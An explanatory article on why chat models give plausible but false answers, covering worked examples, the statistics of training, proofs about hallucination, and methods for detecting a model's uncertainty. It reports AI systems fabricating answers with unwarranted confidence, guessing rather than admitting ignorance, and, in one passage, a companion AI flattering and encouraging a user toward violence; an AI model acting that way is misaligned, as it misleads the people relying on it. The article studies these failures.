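# Plausible, true and unknown answers in chat models

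## What are plausible, true and unknown answers, and why does the difference matter?

Chat models, or AI assistants, are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is false, and the false answers are written as fluently and confidently as the true ones, even when the model has no way to determine the answer.

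On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. They report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a *Nature* paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials don't spell PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

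All three are wrong, though the letters do have real meanings. One is the Production Guild of Great Britain, which Kalai and colleagues give in a diagram. Another is the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues developed to represent the variation between many genomes (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024). None of the assistants said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters. ChatGPT came closest, saying that PGGB can mean different things in different contexts, but it still gave a wrong meaning.

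### How developers make a chat model

Chat models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. After "The capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". Nobody labels the statements in the collection as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, which doesn't always help the user.

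Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. Developers first train the model on demonstrations of good answers, then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. More recently, they have added automatic rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. An abstention is a response that declines to answer because the model doesn't have the answer, such as "I don't know". Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is not an abstention, since the model may have the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes caveats and partial answers that point out which part of the question can't be answered.

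Calibration is how well confidence matches results. Kalai and colleagues use the usual comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration doesn't imply knowledge, because a forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet.

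### Text, world and model

An answer is plausible if its text looks like something that would be right. For example, a date is a plausible answer to a question about a birthday. The answer is true if it matches the world. A model knows the answer if training has left it able to produce the fact reliably rather than by luck. Knowing, in this sense, doesn't imply that the model has beliefs or experience.

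Kalai and colleagues express plausible and true answers in symbols. They split a set *X* of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, so that *X* = *V* ∪ *E*. For one person's birthday, in a fixed date format, there are 365 plausible dates. One is in *V* and the other 364 are in *E*, though all of them look equally good. An abstention also counts as valid, so a model with no knowledge of birthdays could still avoid every error by abstaining.

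A guess can also be correct. In OpenAI's example, a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday and guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it is right, the answer is plausible and true but still a guess, and anyone who checks it against the facts might credit the model with knowledge it lacks.

A model can also reply "I don't know" to a question it can answer. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. An "I don't know" is therefore some evidence that the model can't answer, but it is far from conclusive.

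Asking a chatbot the same question again sometimes reveals that it was guessing. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. A user who asked for the title only once would have seen one confident answer and no sign that the next would differ. Matching answers prove less than conflicting ones, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

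### Four kinds of unknown

"Unknown" covers several situations, and the right response differs between them.

Some facts are missing from what a model learned in training. A private person's birthday may appear once in the training text, in an obituary, or not at all. The right response is "I don't know", or a search if the assistant can run one. The same applies to news from after training ended. When Kirichenko and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, for the current audience score of a television series, it replied that its information stopped in September 2023 and pointed to the website that publishes the score. Web search fills many of these gaps, but it won't find a birthday that isn't listed online. ChatGPT now has search enabled by default, according to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*

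Some facts are unknown to everyone. When asked which country will host the 2050 Olympics, Qwen answered that the organisers had not chosen one yet and that they normally choose several years ahead. This is better than just "I don't know", which would be accurate but would leave the user thinking that somebody else knows.

Some questions rest on a false premise, such as "When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" Any date would mislead, and the right response is that Mark Twain wrote it. OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered that Orwell wrote the book from 1938 to 1939 and named his publishers. It also dated the American publication to June 1938, before the book was supposedly finished. Much newer models still answer questions with false premises. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the model Jev chose a substantive answer to 52 of 100 multiple-choice questions about an organ that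 does not exist.

**Some questions are too vague to answer.** Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. Even a model with complete information about prednisone couldn't answer, so it should ask for the weight.

The difference matters because it determines what the assistant should do next. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate flaws in the question from gaps in the model. The assistant should ask the user about a flawed question, and use search or another tool to fill a gap in the model. The 18 models they tested did not reliably attribute their uncertainty to the right source. Many were decent at spotting flawed questions but much worse at identifying sound questions they couldn't answer.

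Whether a question is vague or the model is missing a fact also varies from model to model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends on what the model knows, and PGGB shows how this changes the right response. A model that has learned about both the guild and the genome software faces an ambiguous question and should ask which one the user means. If it has learned about only one of them, it has no reason to ask, and if it has learned about neither, it lacks a fact.

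A model can also detect an ambiguity without asking a clarifying question. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), the Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

### What OpenAI said in 2022

OpenAI knew about this problem when it launched ChatGPT. The first limitation listed in its launch post of 30 November 2022 is that the model sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI called this hard to fix and gave three reasons, which are easier to understand once you know how it said the model was trained. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushed ChatGPT towards replies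 that the reward model scored highly.

The first reason was that during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". The reward model predicts what a trainer would prefer. If the trainer doesn't check a claim, a convincing invention can score higher than an honest admission of doubt, and training then reinforces the invention. This has changed since 2022 for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result and the reward can depend on whether it is correct, but there is usually no such program for a question about local history or somebody's career.

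OpenAI's next reason was that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it knew exactly which 70, it could decline the other 30 and lose no correct answers. But if it has only a rough idea, training it to withhold most of the wrong answers will make it withhold some right ones too. How many depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

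The last reason is the least obvious. OpenAI wrote that demonstrations mislead the model because the ideal answer "depends on what the model knows", while the demonstration shows what the human knows. Suppose an honest trainer happens to know an obscure birthday and writes it down. If the model also knows the date, it learns to state what it knows. If it doesn't, it learns to answer questions about obscure birthdays with a confident date. An equally honest trainer who writes "I don't know" can do the opposite damage, by teaching the model to withhold something it knew.

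The list also includes two related problems. OpenAI conceded that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous query meant when they should have asked. It also blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on the trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

### Why some call this the central problem

Within days of ChatGPT's launch, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried it on basic questions about information security. He concluded that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer", VentureBeat reported in December 2022. The core argument for treating plausible but wrong answers as the main problem with assistants is that people mostly ask about things they don't know, where they are least able to catch an error.

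Unmarked errors make a model less useful than its error rate alone suggests. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are false and nothing marks them. A user who must avoid mistakes has to check all 100. If the model made the same 5 errors but flagged 10 answers as doubtful, including all the false ones, the user could check just those 10.

Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, added that fact-checkers eventually notice a false claim that spreads in public, but the only reader of a false claim in a private chat is the person who wanted an answer.

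Experiments on users mostly support the worry. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Given OpenAI's remark that trainers liked long answers, it seems that human ratings can reward length even though it makes errors harder to doubt.

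UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, describes two gaps in the same experiments. The first is between what models know and what people think they know, and the second is between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so the model had usable information about its own reliability that its ordinary answers did not convey.

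Telling users to be more sceptical is a poor substitute. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The harmful effect is statistically modest, but the pattern is what one would expect if people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who trusts every answer less loses less when the chatbot is wrong but more when it is right.

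General warnings about possible errors do little to help users notice false answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the studies on this and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Notes on where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited. OpenAI's help page tells users that "Confidence isn't reliability", which is true but is a general warning. Even professionals with strong reasons to check answers don't always do it. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that an AI system made up.

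### The case that other failures matter more

The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine, where the worst errors are often things the model leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested models on cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions, such as a missing test or referral, made up more than 80% of the severe errors, according to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). Most of that harm would therefore remain even if a model stopped hallucinating.

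*IatroBench* (2026) similarly found that all six models it tested did more harm on average by omission than by wrong recommendations. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by wrong recommendations. Claude Opus did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the physicians' annotations behind NOHARM.

Some failures involve no factual question. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) discusses, among many other traits, sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, which can lead users into delusions. The paper mentions a man whom an AI companion encouraged to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Better calibration on factual questions would not have helped him. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies this concern to regulation, arguing that if flattery and false consensus are part of the problem, a narrow accuracy standard will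 miss them.

Another objection is that people may still reach wrong answers when they use accurate models. In a medical study cited by Blanchard and colleagues, members of the public working with leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, so at least part of the problem arose in the conversation. The participants also did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

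If "central" means "causes the most harm", the medical results count heavily against the claim, at least in medicine, where people need a complete plan more than a single fact. But reducing hallucinations can increase omissions. The obvious way to cut false statements is to make a model more cautious, and OpenAI warned in 2022 that caution also removes good answers. In a clinic, withholding a good answer is an omission, which is no easier for the patient to spot than an invention, because someone who doesn't know which test they need can't notice that the reply left it out.

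## Why does learning from text produce false statements that sound right?

Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model can be expected to produce false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. Their proof compares producing a valid text with recognising one. A base model that is bad at recognising valid texts will also be bad at producing them.

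### The "is it valid?" problem

The task is to label each statement in a set as valid or not. Half of the statements come from the same error-free source as the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from *E*, the set of plausible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

A base model can tell valid texts from errors without further training, because it gives every text a probability. Kalai and colleagues accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread its probability evenly over all of them.

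The theorem connects this test to what the model writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. This ratio is usually small because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration term, *δ*, is the difference between the share of real text that passes the threshold and the share of the model's text that does. If those shares are 70% and 75%, *δ* is 5 percentage points.

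Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training, and ignore abstentions for now. Nothing in the training data favors any date, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the pile, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date passes the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound is therefore 100% − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

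To see why the bound holds in general, consider the two ways the test can go wrong.

The test can make a mistake by accepting an error. Errors make up half the pile, so each one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The test accepts only texts that the model generates with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the test's misclassification rate.

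It can also reject a valid text. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. Real text is half the pile, so this adds 15 points to the misclassification rate. If *δ* is zero, the model also writes below-threshold texts 30% of the time. Hardly any of these can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the 15 points of misclassification. A model with a larger *δ* might write such texts less often, which is why the bound subtracts *δ*.

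### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that really occurs. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of real text, but the model gives them a total probability of 75%. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty changes under this rescaling at a rate exactly equal in size to *δ*, the gap between the two percentages. If *δ* isn't close to zero, training can still easily reduce the penalty, at least in a model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

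The evidence from real models is indirect. The OpenAI preprint reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But choosing between four letters is much simpler than writing free text, where nobody can easily list all the plausible errors.

The calibration term also explains how a model can avoid errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never says anything false. But if the phrase makes up 1% of real text and 100% of the model's output, *δ* is 99 points, which is too large for the bound to be useful. A model that only recites its training text also makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated because it gives no probability to valid texts it hasn't seen. A perfect copy of the real distribution would be calibrated and error-free, but learning one would take too much data to be practical.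 Without such a copy, a model has to depart from the statistics of real text to avoid errors, and pretraining pushes it to match them.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow patterns that a model can learn. Someone who has seen enough sums can work out a new one. Birthdays have no such pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will make errors by counting singletons, which are questions answered exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. An "I don't know" in the training data doesn't count as an answer.

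The idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 12%. This is because, if we treat each record in turn as the latest, the bird would have been a new species in exactly those 12 cases.

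The singleton rate likewise estimates how often the answer to a new question will be missing from the training data. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, the basic Good-Turing estimate from 100 million examples has a 99% probability of being within about 0.06 percentage points of the true rate. With 1,000 examples, the margin is about 19 points.

The remaining step is to show that the model can't recognise the missing answers. Its probabilities can't depend on a birthday it never saw, so the proof treats that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. The test then misclassifies half of the pile on average, whichever dates the model favours. Doubling that half gives the full share of missing answers, so the error rate should be at least roughly the singleton rate.

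Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not cover questions or abstentions. Their example was a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and when. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. Collecting more text may not help much, because in many power-law distributions, where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

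Adding honest abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that stores every birthday in its training text. When asked about anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as people do in real text about that person, and otherwise gives a random date. The model learned that rate from people's answers, which are unrelated to the birthdays it has stored.

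### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, with *N* training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know". If the number of wrong answers varies between questions, |*E*| is the number for the question with the fewest.

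Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday facts and 20% of them appear once. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/|*E*| is about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4 and its square root is 10,000, so the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 1.5 points. Subtracting both from 20% leaves 18%, before subtracting the calibration term, *δ*. If *δ* is 3 points, a base model would have to get at least 15% of birthday questions wrong.

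In this example, the theorem also gives an upper limit of 20.1% on the error rate of the model that remembers what it has seen and otherwise guesses or abstains. The lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated model can achieve is therefore between about 18% and 20%.

With only 1,000 facts, the sampling term is (35 + 41.4)/31.6, or 242 percentage points. The bound is then about −222%, which gives no information because an error rate can't be below zero. The model might still invent many birthdays, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. At a singleton rate of 20%, the bound rises above zero only at around 330,000 facts.

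The bound is also uninformative for widely repeated facts. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

### Errors with other causes

Missing facts are one reason a model might fail to tell valid texts from errors. The general theorem also covers other reasons, because it depends only on the misclassification rate, not its cause.

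**A model can represent a task badly.** Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Suppose one has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the words "out of", so it must give the same probabilities for both sentences. If it picks "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time for "She" and 70% for "He", an average error rate of 50%. Any other split gives the same average, however much text the model was trained on.

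Modern models have had a similar problem with counting letters. When the OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as four pieces (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. This suggests that V3 failed because of how it handled the task, not because it lacked a fact.

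**An answer can be too hard to compute.** If an encryption system is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the right decryption of a message from a wrong one, so the misclassification rate is close to 50%. A calibrated model trained on correct decryptions would therefore give wrong ones almost every time, although "I don't know" would be a valid response.

**A prompt can be unlike anything in the training text.** The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" This question may be rare in the training text, and some models may answer it incorrectly. Kalai and Vempala give a harder case, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no true continuation, but the natural one is a list of names. The theorem assumes that users' questions resemble the training examples, so real error rates could well be higher than the bound.

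**People can be wrong too.** For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They tested GPT-3, GPT-2, GPT-Neo/J and a model based on T5. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks at the time.

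This result makes sense if the models learned the false answers from their training text, because a model that imitates human writing better also imitates its misconceptions better. Repetition makes this kind of error worse. Unlike a singleton, a superstition that appears on a thousand websites gives the model many examples to imitate, so training makes the model likely to repeat it.

The scores are out of date. They predate ChatGPT, and the OpenAI preprint cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also don't measure general truthfulness, because Lin and colleagues chose questions likely to elicit false answers.

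### How well the theory fits

Invented references are the most awkward case for the singleton explanation. Academics advertise their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's web page and CV and in several indexes. Few papers should therefore be singletons, yet models have been notorious for making up titles. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala add that a model has limited capacity and must also store many other kinds of information.

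That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The general theorem fits any error with a high misclassification rate, so invented references could hardly have refuted it. The prediction based on the singleton rate is more specific, but it gives no reason to expect invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

The theory also relies on simplifications, most of which favor the model. It assumes that the training text has no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact, and dropping either assumption should lead to more false statements. However, the assumption that facts have no pattern can make the model look less accurate than it is. Kalai and Vempala note that someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, so a model could correctly guess a meal it never read about.

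*Innovation* (2026) examines another weak point in Kalai and Vempala's version. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, but some may be much more common in future text than others, one of the terms the bound subtracts grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely to appear than the rest.

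Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would suggest a slope twice as steep, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

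They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, models trained on fewer one-off facts made fewer false statements. They also damaged the models' calibration on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving under normal training. This supports the theory's surprising implication that a model can make fewer false statements by becoming less calibrated.

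In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition made it worse. The 8–10% figure is more relevant than the 40% figure because most current chat models share GPT-2's basic design, in which each piece of text depends only on what came before. The test models were also tiny by current standards, and repeating examples may make a model bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. Kalai and colleagues say that the study largely corroborates their theory. It does support the direction of the effects, but Miao and Kearns found that the exact strengths varied too much between models and datasets to be useful.

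### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that false answers are inevitable, using a proof that doesn't depend on training data or calibration. They list all the language models that run in a reasonable (polynomial) time, which includes every existing one, at every stage of their training. They also list every possible question. They then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong about infinitely many questions, they make the right answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list.

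The proof is sound, but it relies on an imaginary world designed to make the models wrong. A calculator that correctly answers 11 to "3 + 8" would be wrong in some world of this kind. Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice if people almost never ask the questions that produce them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang, 2025) makes the broader point in its title. Xu and colleagues' more practical argument is that some problems take longer to solve than any model has time for. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge.

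Other researchers have studied whether a model can avoid errors without becoming too narrow. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game in which an adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list that may be infinite, then reveals the language's strings one by one. The learner wins if, after some point, it produces only new strings that belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always win, even when it can never identify the language.

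*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains the method. The learner keeps a chain of languages that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from far down the chain. Eventually the true language is in the chain, and every string from the languages below it is valid. The method sacrifices breadth. If the true language is the even numbers, the learner might end up producing only powers of two, which are always valid and infinite in number but make up a vanishing share of the even numbers.

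*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether this drawback is avoidable. Its demanding standard for breadth requires that the model eventually be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. According to the OpenAI preprint's summary of the result, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

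Later work found the trade-off to be less severe. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method that produces only valid strings in the long run and still covers a share of the language that does not shrink to zero. What a learner can achieve depends on the languages. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for every combination of coverage and error rate there is a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that combination but no stricter one. Researchers do not yet know when a learner can gain coverage by accepting more errors.

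These results don't show that a model must make false statements if it is allowed to decline to answer. The OpenAI preprint describes a program that answers what it can look up in a database of questions and answers or compute with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Because such a program avoids hallucinating, the preprint claims that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk about the work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero, although most tests reward guessing.

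The counterexample shows that false statements are not strictly inevitable, but such a program would be a poor assistant because people want answers to questions that aren't in its database. A chat model that tries to answer those questions can avoid false statements only by abstaining whenever it would be wrong. To do that without also withholding many right answers, it needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

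## Can a model tell from the inside whether it knows the answer?

Some critics think a language model has no internal signal of whether it knows the answer, because truth plays no part in how it works. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the argument with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

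In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) think "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's falsehoods better than "hallucination", because the model is indifferent to whether its output is true. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts, or at least his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may say something true but misrepresents his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues don't insist that ChatGPT also tries to mislead people about its aims, because that would require intentions, and they are not confident that chatbots have any. Their *Correction* (2024) expresses the same doubt.

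Calling a model "indifferent" to truth can mean that nothing makes it aim at truth, or that nothing in it distinguishes true statements from false ones. Pretraining rewards likely text, so it doesn't make the model aim at truth. But a system can carry information about something it has no stake in, as a thermometer does. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make a similar point in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, although they doubt most claims to have found beliefs in these systems. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, because much of what people write describes the world, but experiments are needed to show whether models do this. An assistant can decide when to abstain without caring about truth, as long as it has information about what is true and that information affects what it writes.

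### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest test is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), mostly at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The model first answered a question. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "A".

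When the largest models rated how likely their own answers were to be correct, the answers rated above 50% were right considerably more often than their answers overall. The ratings improved when a model saw several of its attempts at the question before judging one, which makes sense because disagreement between attempts is a sign of guessing.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would get it right. Each model answered every training question 30 times, and its share of right answers became the target. If 21 of the 30 were right, the model should predict 70%. The prediction rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer to the prompt. However, the predictions were less well calibrated on kinds of questions that the training had not included.

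These results suggest that something inside a model relates to truth. But they date from 2022 and come mostly from base models, and post-training can damage calibration, as it did with GPT-4. Users also see only a model's words, not its probabilities. When Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), most of the figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. That looks more like an imitation of how people talk about confidence than a report of an internal estimate.

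### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach is to ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They drew ten answers to each question, using a setting that lets replies vary. Another language model then compared pairs of answers, and two answers went into the same cluster if each implied the other.

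Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters. In its simplest form it is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in cluster *i*. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

Suppose someone asks ten times where an obscure chemist was born. Six replies mean Lyon, three mean Grenoble and one means Dijon. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

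*H* = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

If all ten replies mean Lyon, *H* is zero, however the model words them. If they name ten different cities, *H* is 2.30, the maximum for ten replies. Without the sorting step, ten different ways of saying "Lyon" would also score 2.30, so a model that knew the answer would look as if it were guessing. The three titles a chatbot gave for Kalai's dissertation would score ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three replies.

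The AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, is here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the sorting step and 0.70 for a version of Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false check.

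This signal is useful, but it still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round, and it requires generating ten answers per question. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another try could easily give a different one.

### Reading truth from internal activity

A model might also carry information that never reaches its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that between reading words and writing them, a model works with long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to detect, for example, whether a statement is true. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

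Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without telling them which statements were true. They wrote each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations for both. They then adjusted the activations so that the probe couldn't simply read off which word was there. The probe gave each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No", and training minimised

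(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from meeting that condition by answering 50% to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate under misleading prompts meant to induce wrong answers.

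In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements labelled true or false, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They subtracted the model's average activations for the false statements from its average for the true ones to get a "truth direction". Directions found on one topic often worked on others. They also did better than a probe for how likely a text was. Without that comparison, a model that only tracked what people tend to write could seem to track truth.

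They then shifted the activations along this direction while a model was judging statements, which made it more likely to label false statements true, or true ones false. This is the most convincing of these results because it shows that the model uses the information.

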